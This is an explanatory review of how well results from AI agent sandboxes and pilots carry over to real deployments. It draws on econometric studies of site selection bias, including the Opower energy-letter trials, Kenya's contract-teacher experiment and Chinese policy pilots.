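# External validity of AI agent evaluations: sandboxes, staged pilots and field deployments

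## What it means for an agent test to carry over

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools or acting on its surroundings. For example, a coding agent reads a bug report, edits files and runs the tests, while a customer-service agent looks up an order, applies the shop's refund policy and issues the refund. Developers and buyers test agents before relying on them, usually in a different setting from the one where the agents will work. Whether a finding from one setting holds in another is a question of external validity, a term from the social sciences, where researchers have studied the problem for decades.

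Agents are tested in three kinds of setting. A sandbox is a simulated or sealed-off environment in which an agent's actions have no outside effect. One example is a copy of a web shop with invented orders and a language model that plays the customer, known as a simulated user. A staged pilot is limited real use of a system that expands, or becomes less supervised, as results come in. Field deployment is ordinary use by the people and organisations the system is supposed to serve. Much of the sandbox's appeal is practical, because tests with real people are slow and expensive (Caban 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*).

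A test lacks internal validity if it gives a wrong answer about the tasks and people in it. Caban cites an agent that did nothing at all and still passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability*, a review by the economist John List (2020), reports the common view that internal validity has to come first, because a result distorted by systematic error leaves nothing to generalise. External validity concerns which other people, situations and times the result holds for. List notes that testing more users from the same population makes the result more precise for that population but does not necessarily improve it for a different one.

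An internally valid agent test can still understate or overstate how useful the agent would be in practice. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of test set-ups that stop the agent after a fixed time or number of steps, as most do. In one analysis of cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) up to 50 million, so a test with a low token limit probably understates what the agent would do for a user who let it run. A score that counts only correct answers overstates the agent's usefulness if those answers are too poor in other respects for a company to build into its work.

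### Success rates and treatment effects

Agent benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare systems. They mostly report a success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of how to test agents on fewer tasks, uses ten public benchmarks, from software engineering to web navigation, and calculates success rates by coding each outcome as success or failure.

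A treatment effect is the outcome with the system minus the outcome that would have occurred without it. If a firm's clerks close 80% of cases unaided and an agent closes 84%, the effect of handing the cases to the agent is plus 4 percentage points. At a firm whose clerks close 90%, the same 84% success rate would mean an effect of minus 6 points. Economists study effects because they advise on choices between alternatives. A government, for example, wants to know how much a training programme adds to what people would have earned anyway. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the programme, so economists randomly assign some people to it and compare them with the rest.

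AI researchers have begun to run trials of this kind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies that randomly assign who gets access to an AI system and who doesn't. It distinguishes "treatment effect" from "uplift", a common word for such results in AI safety, because "uplift" implies an improvement and an effect can be zero or negative. It also advises reading any single study as evidence about one combination of people, tasks, organisation and AI system.

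Benchmarks come closest to a comparison when they report a human score, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for every benchmark. Even this only compares an agent working alone with a person working alone. When a firm adopts an agent, people usually end up checking and correcting its work, and the time they spend is part of the effect of adoption.

Benchmarks also rank agents against each other. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested six ways of choosing a subset of tasks on eight benchmarks and found that the subsets preserved the agents' rankings better than their absolute scores. In the hardest of its five set-ups, the best selection method still ordered 90% of agent pairs correctly. The paper argues against reading the scores as absolute capability, partly because benchmark tasks are a convenience sample, not chosen to represent the work that agents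 will meet. The scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. Some researchers now state the sampling limit explicitly. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes its retail results as conditional on the 30 tasks it sampled.

### Four assumptions and a formula

In *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005) worked out the conditions under which the measured effect of a job-training programme in one place predicts its effect in another. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) restated these conditions in a slightly weaker form.

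The notation is short. T is 1 for a person who gets the treatment and 0 for a person who does not. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that person is τ = Y(1) − Y(0). X stands for the characteristics that the researcher has recorded. D is 1 for people in the sample, where the test took place, and 0 for people in the target population, about whom somebody has to decide. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given". Allcott's four assumptions are:

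1. Unconfoundedness: T ⊥ (Y(1), Y(0)) | X. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with it or without it.
2. Overlap: 0 < Pr(T = 1 | X = x) < 1. Every kind of person has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without.
3. External unconfoundedness: D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)) | X. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the size of the effect has nothing to do with whether they belong to the sample or to the target.
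4. External overlap: 0 < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1. Every kind of person in the target also turns up in the sample.

If all four hold, sample data are enough to estimate the average effect in the target:

E[τ | D = 0] = E[ E[Y | T = 1, D = 1, X] − E[Y | T = 0, D = 1, X] | D = 0 ]

For each kind of person in the sample, the formula subtracts the average outcome of the untreated from the average outcome of the treated. It then averages these differences, weighting each kind by its share of the target population instead of its share of the sample. In the proof, external unconfoundedness makes the effect for each kind of person the same in the sample and the target, and unconfoundedness makes that effect equal to the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people of that kind in the sample. The two overlap conditions ensure there are people of each kind to compare.

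Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness and overlap, but not their external counterparts, which concern how people came to be in one place rather than another. Hotz and colleagues add that the characteristics worth recording may also differ, because those that explain who enrols in a programme do not necessarily explain who lives where.

Hotz and colleagues required both outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), to be independent of place. Allcott's version is weaker because it requires this only of the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Anyone who carries over an agent's benchmark success rate is carrying over Y(1) itself, and so needs its level to be the same in both places for each kind of user or task.

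### Tidy and untidy records

Suppose an agent that processes invoices completes 90% of its tasks at firms with tidy records and 60% at firms with untidy ones, and every firm supplies the same number of tasks. In a pilot, 80% of the firms have tidy records, so the success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. In the target population, only 30% do, so the success rate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%. A vendor who quotes the pilot figure to the target population overstates the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points.

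An analyst can recover the 69% from pilot data by keeping the two success rates and replacing the pilot's weights of 80 and 20 with the target's weights of 30 and 70. This reweighting is possible only if the pilot recorded which firms were tidy and included some untidy ones.

Now suppose the pilot firms also have staff who fill in missing dates or correct supplier names before the agent reads an invoice, without recording the repairs. These repairs make no difference at tidy firms, but at untidy firms they raise the agent's success rate from 45% to 60%. The target firms have no such staff, so their true success rate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 45 = 58.5%, while the reweighted pilot figure is still 69%. Two untidy firms that look identical in the data now have different results depending on whether they were in the pilot, so place is no longer independent of the outcome.

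Recording the repairs would not be enough to correct the prediction. If every pilot firm has repair staff and no target firm does, the pilot includes no untidy firms without repair staff, so it cannot provide the 45% figure and external overlap fails. Hotz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the local economy, since anything that takes a single value throughout a location will "automatically fail the support condition", their name for overlap.

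Suppose that, in this example, clerks without the agent complete 80% of tasks at tidy firms and 40% at untidy ones. With the repairs in place everywhere, the agent adds 10 percentage points at tidy firms and 20 at untidy ones, which averages to 12 points in the pilot and 17 in the target. The treatment effect is therefore larger in the target, even though the success rate with the agent is 15 points lower there.

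If the target firms have no repair staff, the agent's advantage over clerks there depends on whom the repairs had been helping. If clerks relied on the corrected invoices as much as the agent did, both lose 15 points at untidy firms and the gap between them stays at 20. The predicted average effect of 17 points is then still right, although the predicted success rate is wrong. If the repairs had helped only the agent, its advantage at untidy firms shrinks to 5 points and the average effect across the target firms falls to 6.5.

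Reweighting has a mixed record on real data. Hotz and colleagues used four randomised trials of job-training programmes from the 1980s, in Arkansas, Virginia, San Diego and Baltimore. Training raised employment in the first year by 2 percentage points in Arkansas and by 12 in San Diego. The researchers matched each untrained person in one location with the most similar untrained people in the other three (by schooling, family and earnings over the previous year), and used the matches to predict how the first group would fare. Nobody in these groups had received training, so any remaining gap came from differences in the people or their surroundings. They then did the same for trainees, where a gap that was absent among untrained people would have pointed to differences between the programmes. For people who had worked in the previous year, the adjustment removed many of the differences between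 locations, among both trainees and untrained people. It did worse for people with no recent work. A company with agent pilots at several firms could run the same two-step check if each pilot kept a group working without the agent.

Whether a result carries over may depend more on the characteristics of the place than on those of the people. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015) repeated one natural experiment 166 times with census data from around the world, estimating how the sexes of a family's children affect further births and parents' work. Knowing the traits of the place and period reduced their prediction errors more than knowing those of the individuals. That is one setting, far from office software, but it is a reason to record how a firm runs its systems as carefully as who its users are during a pilot.

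### One site and many sites

Allcott defines a site as a setting where a programme might run. It consists of a population, the treatment as people there implement it, and an economic environment. For an agent, these are its users and their tasks, how a firm has installed it (model version, tools, permissions, human checks), and surrounding conditions such as the firm's suppliers and rules. Any of these can change the result.

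When the evidence comes from one site and the decision concerns one other site, external unconfoundedness amounts to assuming that the effect is the same at both sites for people with the same characteristics. Allcott calls this assumption homogeneous site effects and considers it rarely plausible, but everyone who applies a single-site result elsewhere relies on it, knowingly or not. Choosing the test site by lottery does not help much, since a randomly chosen firm can still differ from the firm that wants a prediction.

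When the sample and the target each include many sites, a weaker assumption is enough. Effects may differ from site to site as long as the average across sample sites equals the average across target sites for people with the same characteristics. Allcott calls this "no site selection bias". For example, suppose that 40% of untidy firms in the population have repair staff. A large random sample of firms will have the same share, so the test measures a success rate of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51% at untidy firms, even if nobody notices the repairs. It then correctly predicts 62.7% for a population that is 30% tidy.

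When firms volunteer instead, the first to come forward may well be those with staff to spare for looking after a new system. If 80% of the untidy volunteers have repair staff, the measured rate at untidy firms is 57% and the prediction is 66.9%, which is about four points too high. Adding a hundred similar volunteers would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

Random selection of sites is hard to achieve. Evaluators of the programmes under the US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 hoped to draw sites at random from 20 groups defined by size, region and quality. They approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed. The resulting error can overstate or understate a programme's effect. Capable organisations are more willing to host a trial and may benefit more from the treatment, but Allcott notes that an innovative organisation may already run several good programmes and gain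 little from one more.

### From the laboratory to the field

Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, classified experiments by how close they come to ordinary life in six respects: the subject pool, the information subjects bring, the commodity, the task or trading rules, the stakes and the environment. They also warned against treating a field experiment as a laboratory experiment with less control. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, reduces the classification to who takes part, in what environment, and whether they know they are being studied.

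| Design | Participants | Environment | Aware of the study? | Nearest agent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Convenience sample, often students | Constructed | Yes | Sandbox with invented tasks and simulated users |
| Artefactual field experiment | People from the target market | Constructed | Yes | Sandbox in which a firm's own staff play the users |
| Framed field experiment | People from the target market | Natural | Yes | Staged pilot |
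| Natural field experiment | People from the target market | Natural | No | Randomised comparison within a field deployment |

The last column is an analogy, because List's participants are people and many sandboxes contain none. A field deployment belongs on the top rung only if someone assigns the agent at random. List counts the A/B tests of companies such as Amazon and Uber, in which customers unknowingly receive different versions of a service, as natural field experiments. A company that gives everyone the agent at once learns the agent's success rate but has no comparison group.

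List expresses the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in the natural setting under study as a sum:

τ(lab) − τ° = Δ(S) + Δ(E) + Δ(A) + Δ(P)

Here τ° is the average effect on the people in that setting when they act as usual, unaware of any study. Δ(S) comes from studying the wrong population, Δ(E) from the constructed environment, Δ(A) from the participants' awareness of the study, and Δ(P) from people being more likely to sign up if they expect to gain. An artefactual experiment removes Δ(S), a framed one also removes Δ(E), and a natural one removes all four. A staged pilot with volunteer users therefore still has the errors from awareness and participation.

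These gaps can be large. In the dictator game, a standard laboratory test of generosity, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. About 60 to 80% of players give something. When researchers made players earn the money first and guaranteed them full anonymity, over 95% gave nothing.

List argues that economists should not abandon the laboratory because of such findings, since laboratory and field experiments measure different things. Laboratory experiments' share of articles in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000. An experimenter in a laboratory controls the environment but can study only people who agree to come, whereas a natural field experiment includes whoever was in the market that day, in an environment the researcher has to accept. Laboratory experimenters can also ensure that participants do not influence each other, receive the treatment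 assigned to them, and remain under observation. In the field, a researcher has to show that these conditions hold, and with AI they can easily fail, for instance when employees in the group without the agent use one of their own.

The division of labour looks similar for agents. In a sandbox, a developer can present the same invoice a hundred times, with and without the missing date, and find out exactly what makes the agent fail. Only a test in a live firm can show that staff had been filling in the dates. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) likewise argues that a fair comparison of models needs matched conditions, which sandboxes supply, and that controlled and live tests provide complementary evidence and cannot replace each other.

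Complementary evidence need not carry equal weight in a particular decision. List writes that field studies in working markets measure something closer to what a policymaker needs, and the same presumably holds for a firm deciding whether to rely on an agent. But even a perfect natural field experiment yields τ° only for the place where it ran. List's example is a retailer that has measured an effect on its Atlanta customers in 2026 and a policymaker who needs the figure for Phoenix in 2030. None of the four designs closes that gap. The energy-saving trials of the US company Opower were natural field experiments by this classification, but predictions from the first ten overstated the savings at the next 101 sites.

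## Opower: 111 energy trials and the sites that came first

Measuring site selection bias requires many trials of the same treatment, each large enough to give a reliable result. Such collections are rare. The US job-training trials averaged about 270 people per site, too few to rule out that chance alone produced the differences between sites. Allcott's 2015 study had far better data, from 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving letter. The trials covered 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States.

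### The letter and the trials

Electricity companies, known as utilities, paid Opower to mail Home Energy Reports to their customers. Each report is a two-page letter in the utility's name. A bar chart on the first page compares the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size. The second page usually has energy-saving tips suited to the household's past use.

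Opower enrolled households automatically, mailing the letters to a random share of eligible customers and keeping the rest as a control group. Anyone who wanted the letters to stop had to call the utility, and only about 0.6% did so in the first year. Allcott measured the effect over that year as a percentage of the control group's electricity use because percentages generalized better from site to site. Relative to its average, the effect varied 57% more across sites when he measured it in kilowatt-hours.

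A site is a group of customers who entered a trial together. Some utilities later extended the programme to further groups, so 58 utilities account for 111 sites. Unlike job training, which can mean very different things in different towns, the letters were nearly the same everywhere except in frequency, which the analysis adjusts for. Differences between sites therefore probably came from the customers and their surroundings, not from the treatment.

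On average the letters cut electricity use by 1.31%, or 0.47 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to run a 60-watt bulb for about eight hours. The effects ranged from 0.50% to 2.63% across sites. Chance explains little of this spread, since the effects had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points and a typical standard error of 0.18. A forecaster who applied one site's result to the whole country would have predicted first-year savings between $695 million and $3.62 billion, depending on the site.

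### Predicting the later sites

The first ten sites began between March 2008 and October 2009, in several regions of the country. Allcott had meter readings and personal characteristics for 508,295 households at these sites. He had only the measured effects and the customers' average characteristics for the other 101. He could therefore use the early trials to forecast the effects at the later sites, as a policymaker might have done, and compare the forecast with the measured effects.

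He began with twelve household characteristics and dropped, one at a time, those that did not clearly change the letters' effect, which left four. A household whose energy use was 10 percentage points higher relative to its neighbours' saved an extra 0.27 percentage points. Electric heating added about one percentage point to the savings, a swimming pool about 0.6, and each additional 1,000 square feet of floor space about 0.5.

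The first forecast used a linear formula:

predicted effect = effect at the first ten sites + Σ αₖ × (later average of k − early average of k)

Here k indexes the four characteristics, and αₖ is the change in the effect associated with a one-unit increase in characteristic k. Electric heating was more common at the later sites, and this alone raised the forecast by about 0.24 points. The second forecast reweighted the early households to match the later averages, mainly by giving more weight to those with electric heating. Both forecasts adjust for how often the letters were sent.

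| Estimate | Saving (% of electricity use) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67 | |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26 | |
| Later 101 sites, linear forecast | 1.92 | +0.66 |
| Later 101 sites, reweighted forecast | 1.66 | +0.41 |

The errors of 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points are large relative to the true effect of 1.26%. The better forecast was about a third too high and the worse one about half. In a national programme, they would overstate first-year electricity savings by between $560 million and $920 million. A World Bank blog post on an earlier draft noted that a shortfall of this size could change the conclusion about whether the programme was worth its cost.

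Adjusting for household characteristics did not improve the forecast. The unadjusted early figure of 1.67% was about as accurate as the reweighted forecast and more accurate than the linear one. The linear forecasts for individual sites were mostly too high, and they differed significantly from the actual effects at 77 of the 101 sites. Sites with higher forecasts did not have larger effects.

### Why the adjustment failed

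The error might have come from the crude method, which used only the average characteristics of the later sites. To check, Allcott predicted the result at each of the first ten sites from the other nine, using full household data for all ten. A more flexible formula, or leaving out households without close counterparts elsewhere, reduced the typical error by only about 5%. Making no adjustment reduced it more, to 0.41 points from 0.58 with the linear method.

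The decline in savings from early to late sites was just as steep after controlling for local changes in wages or electricity use, so the recession that began in 2007 does not explain it either, though it might have left people with less electricity to save. There is also no sign that the letters got worse. Opower's managers thought that small revisions had, if anything, improved them.

Part of the explanation is that some important differences existed only between utilities. All customers of a utility share its owner and its size, so reweighting households cannot correct for differences in either. On such utility-level characteristics, 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range of the first ten, which is a failure of external overlap.

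Household data can even wrongly predict which utilities will save more, as happened with political leanings. Utilities in more Democratic areas tended to get larger savings, and across US counties such areas tend to be better off and better educated. Within a single early site, however, the Democratic neighbourhoods were poorer, had more renters and often saved less. A forecast based on those local differences would have predicted smaller savings for the utilities that did better, so Allcott left the variable out of his main forecast.

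Adding the utilities' characteristics still explained just under a third of the decline. The rest came from something that nobody had recorded.

### Five possible mechanisms

A characteristic biases a forecast from early sites only if it affects both which sites join and how well the treatment works. Allcott listed five candidate characteristics after talking to Opower's executives and people in the industry. He then compared the first ten utilities with the 48 that followed, and all 58 with the country's 882 large utilities.

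| Mechanism | Reason to suspect it | Link with joining | Link with savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Heavy users have more to cut | None clear between utilities, but many utilities began with their heavier users | Larger among heavy users |
| Population preferences | Richer and greener areas favour conservation | Joined more often, and earlier | Larger |
| Other conservation programmes | They may help the letters work, or leave less to save | None clear | None clear |
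| Size | Large utilities spread the fixed costs, but city customers may not know their neighbours | Joined more often | Probably smaller |
| Ownership | For-profit utilities gain little from saving energy, and their customers may trust them less | Joined late, then in large numbers | Smaller at for-profits |

The evidence is clearest for population preferences and utility ownership. Average income was $59,000 in the areas served by Opower's partner utilities and $49,600 elsewhere. Of the partners, 97% were in states that required energy-saving programmes, compared with 55% of other utilities. Utilities whose populations scored higher on an index of income, education, green voting and similar traits were more likely to join and tended to have larger savings.

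The effect of utility ownership reversed over time. At first, few for-profit utilities were interested in an unproven programme, so Opower relied on innovative and non-profit ones. For-profits joined after the early trials had succeeded and more states had set conservation targets. Their savings were about half a percentage point lower than those of cooperatives and other non-profits. By 2013, for-profits made up 74% of partners but only 15% of the remaining utilities. Ownership had therefore made savings at the first sites higher than could be expected nationally, but by 2013 it was making savings across the whole group lower.

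Selection also happened within utilities, when managers decided which customers would get the letters first. Each additional site at a utility saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. Controlling for households' electricity use removes about a third of that drop, or nearly all of it when savings are measured in kilowatt-hours, so deliberate targeting of heavy users explains much of it. Between utilities, savings fell by about 0.17 percentage points for each year later that a site started. This decline remained after controlling for the order of sites within each utility, so it came mainly from the kind of utility that joined later.

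Selection between utilities was largely unplanned. According to Opower's co-founder Alex Laskey, neither the company nor its first partners knew whether the programme would work at scale, let alone where it would work best. The founders began with personal contacts, cold-called others, and talked to 50 to 100 utilities to get the first ten. A partner can therefore be unrepresentative even if nobody picked it for its expected results.

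The national forecast fell as more sites were included. In a 2014 draft, Allcott used the first ten sites to predict savings of $2.3 billion a year. The average of all 111 sites implies $1.80 billion, and correcting for the characteristics of the utilities reduces this to $1.45 billion. Even that may be too high, because much of the decline remains unexplained. The correction was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites.

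### Door-hangers, microfinance and hospitals

The idea for the letters came from psychology. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues hung handwritten notes on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California. Each note gave the household's electricity use and the neighbourhood average. For a random half of the homes, they added a happy face if the household was below average and a sad face if it was above.

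Heavy users cut their consumption by 6% without the face and by 8% with it. Light users who got no face used 9% more than before, apparently drifting towards the average, while those who got a happy face used about as much as before. A related experiment by Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, found that telling people about their neighbours' conservation changed behaviour more than giving them other reasons to save. Allcott estimates that the effects in this early work were three to six times those at even the first ten Opower sites, and calls this difference strikingly consistent with site selection bias.

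It is weak evidence for that bias, though, because so much else differed. In San Marcos, researchers wrote to the households about the study beforehand, delivered the notes by hand, and took their last meter reading four weeks after the first note. There was also no untreated group, since every household got a note of some kind, so the percentages above only compare use before and after. Households that happen to have a high reading one week tend to use less the next anyway.

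Allcott also looked at who hosts trials in two other fields. One is microfinance, where institutions make small loans, mostly to poor people, and economists have run many experiments. Of 1,903 microfinance institutions in a global database, 35 had been research partners. The partners averaged 850,000 borrowers, compared with 50,000 for the others, and were about eight years older. Their average loan was $580, compared with $1,440, and 37% were non-profits, compared with 64% of the others. Several of these traits suggest that the partners' borrowers default less often, so a measure to reduce default might achieve more at an institution that had never hosted a trial.

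Among 4,653 US hospitals, 1,722 had hosted a drug trial and 1,265 a trial of surgery or radiation. Trial hospitals were much larger, offered more advanced technology and had lower death rates from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. But they also had more complications, and their patients rated communication lower.

In one case, this kind of selection may have harmed patients. Two large trials in the 1990s found that an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Wennberg and colleagues, whose 1998 study Allcott cites, found significantly higher death rates at other hospitals, where some patients might have been better off with drugs. The microfinance and hospital databases show only that trial sites differed from other sites, while the carotid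 example comes close to showing that their results differed too.

### Trials elsewhere or data from the same place

The utilities' choices can still make sense. If a company can serve only a few places at first, or does not know whether its product works, starting with the most responsive customers gives the most benefit for the money. But it is a mistake to treat the first results as typical.

Trials still gave more accurate estimates than two cheaper methods that could cover more sites. Allcott tried both methods on the first ten sites, where the true saving was 1.67%. Comparing the treated households' electricity use before and after the letters, adjusted for weather, gave a saving of 2.92%. Adding a comparison with untreated utilities in the same state gave 2.88%. Both estimates were off by at least 1.2 percentage points, nearly twice the error of the worse forecast for the later sites.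 At individual sites, these methods missed by about 1.8 points on average, whereas using the average trial result from the other nine sites missed by 0.33 points.

*Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) found the opposite for microcredit, migration and education in developing countries, where non-experimental evidence from the right place predicted better than experiments from elsewhere. Pritchett (2023) extended the comparison to the effect of migration on wages in 42 countries and of private schooling on learning in 29. Both findings can hold, because the better predictor depends on whether the true effect differs between places by more than the local non-experimental estimate is biased by other causes. At Opower sites the true effects lay within about two percentage points of each other, and ordinary changes in electricity demand could easily exceed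 a saving of 1 or 2%. Effects can differ far more between countries. Pritchett cites estimates for a single type of teaching programme that differ by an order of magnitude.

Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, goes further and argues that even a trial repeated at many sites can mislead more than observational data. His model concerns "risky" treatments, meaning those that may make things worse at some sites. Each site has a manager who forecasts the effect there and adopts the treatment if the forecast is positive. With τ as the average effect across all sites, a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters gives:

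τ + (effect at adopters − τ) + (untreated outcome of adopters − untreated outcome of non-adopters)

The first bracket is selection on gains, and the second is the difference in starting points. Randomising within a site removes the difference in starting points, but selection on gains remains if managers agree to host trials for the same reason they would adopt the treatment. When the two errors have opposite signs, removing only one can make the total error larger.

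Suppose a new accounting system gets 70% of invoices right at any firm. One firm in five has a poor system that gets 50% right, and the other four have systems that get 75% right. The current average is also 70%, so the new system's average effect across all firms would be zero. Only the firms with poor systems expect to gain, so only they host trials, and the gain is 20 points in every trial, however many researchers run. Comparing adopters, at 70%, with non-adopters, at 75%, gives a loss of 5 points, which is also wrong but much closer to zero.

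In this version of the model, where sites differ only in how well they do without the treatment, the trial has the larger error whenever fewer than half of the sites are willing to host it. If sites differ only in how well they do with the treatment, the two errors are equal. Both results require managers to judge a trial much as they would judge adoption. Managers can do so if they care mostly about the short run, expect to learn little from the trial, or face hosting costs that cancel out the value of learning. If a trial costs the site nothing, affects few of its clients and is expected to produce useful knowledge, every site agrees and the selection error disappears. Letting managers test the treatment themselves and drop it if it fails also tends to favour trials over observational data.

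Opower neither confirms nor refutes the model. Only 10 to 20% of the utilities in those early talks signed up, which fits the model. But the letters carried little risk, since they saved electricity at all 111 sites, and according to Laskey the first utilities could not forecast their own results. The non-experimental estimates also came from before-and-after data at treated sites, not from comparing adopters with non-adopters. Ahlin offers no data of his own and doubts that any of the empirical studies he cites involves a clearly risky treatment.

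### Early adopters of AI agents

These studies did not involve AI, so any parallel with AI agents is an inference. The closest parallel is probably with targeting within an organisation. A firm trying out an agent is likely to start with work that suits the agent, such as routine refunds, and add disputed cases later. The first results would then overstate what the firm gains from expanding, just as results from the first groups of heavy electricity users did.

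Population preferences also have a plausible counterpart. Firms whose staff are keen on AI seem more likely to adopt early, and keen staff may write clearer instructions and work harder to fix failures. As for ownership, banks and hospitals may wait for results from elsewhere, as for-profit utilities did, and then give agents fewer permissions or connect them to older software. The case for the other two mechanisms is weaker. Large firms can more easily afford the set-up, but whether agents do better there is unclear. A firm that has already automated a lot may have tidy records, which help an agent, or only hard cases left.

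Ahlin's assumptions fit AI agents better than they fit Opower's letters. An agent can pay the wrong supplier or delete a file, so a manager who expects little benefit has good reason to refuse a pilot. If the firms that agree are mainly those with poor existing service, pilots will overstate the treatment effect, even if the agent's success rate is the same everywhere.

Site selection may also be harder to detect with AI agents. Opower's letters changed little from 2008 to 2013, so falling savings suggested that later sites differed from earlier ones. Developers replace the models behind agents every few months, so later adopters usually get a better agent than early ones did. If the success rate holds steady from early to late adopters, the later sites could be just as favourable, or a better model could be offsetting worse conditions.

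## Kenya's contract teachers: a pilot that failed under a new operator

Opower supplied the letters at every site, so those trials could not show what happens when a programme changes hands. Many successful pilots change hands, for instance when a government takes over a charity's programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested such a handover in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*. They placed extra teachers in Kenyan primary schools and randomly assigned either a charity or the government to run the programme at each school.

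### One contract, two operators

In early 2011 Kenya's education ministry was about 61,000 teachers short of its target of one for every 40 pupils. Many qualified graduates were waiting for jobs, but permanent teachers earned about $261 a month and the ministry had frozen hiring. Contract teachers had the same kind of training but were paid less and worked on fixed-term contracts, which in theory a school would renew only if the teacher did well. Earlier trials in western Kenya and India had found that contract teachers raised test scores.

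The government announced a national contract-teacher programme in 2009, and the researchers designed their trial as its pilot. The trial covered 192 crowded public schools in all eight provinces, in districts chosen partly because World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, had offices nearby. The researchers sorted the schools into groups of three with similar test scores, class sizes and staffing. In each group, a draw of coloured balls determined which school got no extra teacher, which got one managed by the ministry, and which got one managed by World Vision. The contracts, required qualifications and timetable were the same under both operators.

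The teachers started in June 2010, and pupils sat English and maths tests in October 2011. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.18 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

| Adjustment for scores in 2009 | World Vision | Government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| School's average score in 2009 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
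| Each school compared with itself in 2009 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

The difference between the operators appears only after adjustment for 2009 scores. By chance, the government's schools had scored somewhat higher than World Vision's that year, so similar scores in 2011 meant that pupils in the government's schools had made less progress. Bold and colleagues had good reasons to adjust, because the first tests took place before the draw and checks of the test data found no serious irregularities. But the adjusted differences are only just statistically significant, and they would be more convincing if the raw scores also differed.

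### Why the charity got better results

The draw decided which operator each school got, so site selection cannot explain the difference. The teachers' qualifications apparently cannot explain it either, since the ministry's recruits had more education on average. The ministry's recruits were also more often friends or relatives of school staff or committee members (67% against 37%), but such ties were not associated with smaller gains. Both operators filled the post at nearly nine in ten schools, though World Vision kept it filled slightly longer (13.0 of the 17 months, against 11.6 for the ministry).

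The two operators differed more in how they managed the teachers. The ministry paid its teachers three months late on average, and World Vision paid its teachers two months late. Scores improved less where the delays were longer, and the correlation suggests that the ministry's extra month of delay accounts for about a third of the difference in results between the operators. World Vision's schools were also more likely to have had a monitoring visit (96%, against 85% of the ministry's).

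Politics probably mattered as well. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide under political pressure. The teachers' union sued and organised strikes, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38% of those under the ministry said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of those under World Vision. A fixed-term contract motivates teachers to work harder only if they believe they could lose the job, and the ministry's teachers had reason to doubt that they could.

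In government-run schools, the programme's effect was 0.29 standard deviations lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union, and 0.26 lower where one of the 18,000 teachers worked at the same school. World Vision's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute about half of the difference between the operators to the political reaction. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because union contact was not randomly assigned and the data come from interviews with only 111 teachers.

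A trial therefore tests the organisation running a programme as well as the programme itself. If World Vision had run the whole pilot, external overlap would have failed, and nobody could have predicted the ministry's result from the pilot.

The best form of the programme may also depend on the operator. The trial varied the teachers' pay ($67 or $121 a month), who hired them, and whether the school's committee of parents and staff received training in supervising them. World Vision and the ministry both did best with high pay and a trained committee. But World Vision's largest gain (0.81 standard deviations) came where schools hired the teachers, while the ministry's (0.53) came where officials hired them centrally. Each figure is based on about four schools, so this evidence is suggestive at most. The ministry left the training out of the national programme, and the study could not measure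 that programme's effect on learning.

The trial compared one established charity with one ministry in the middle of a labour dispute, so it does not show that charities generally run programmes better than governments. The Kenyan government has successfully expanded other programmes, including a national deworming campaign.

### China's policy pilots

A government that pilots its own policies avoids a change of operator, but its officials may have reasons to make the pilots succeed. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 policy experiments since 1980. Typically, a central ministry tries a policy in a few provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Official guidance calls for fairly representative sites, but in 80.7% of the experiments the sites had higher economic output per person than the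 places left out. In 50.5% of all experiments, the sites differed from other places by more than chance would easily explain.

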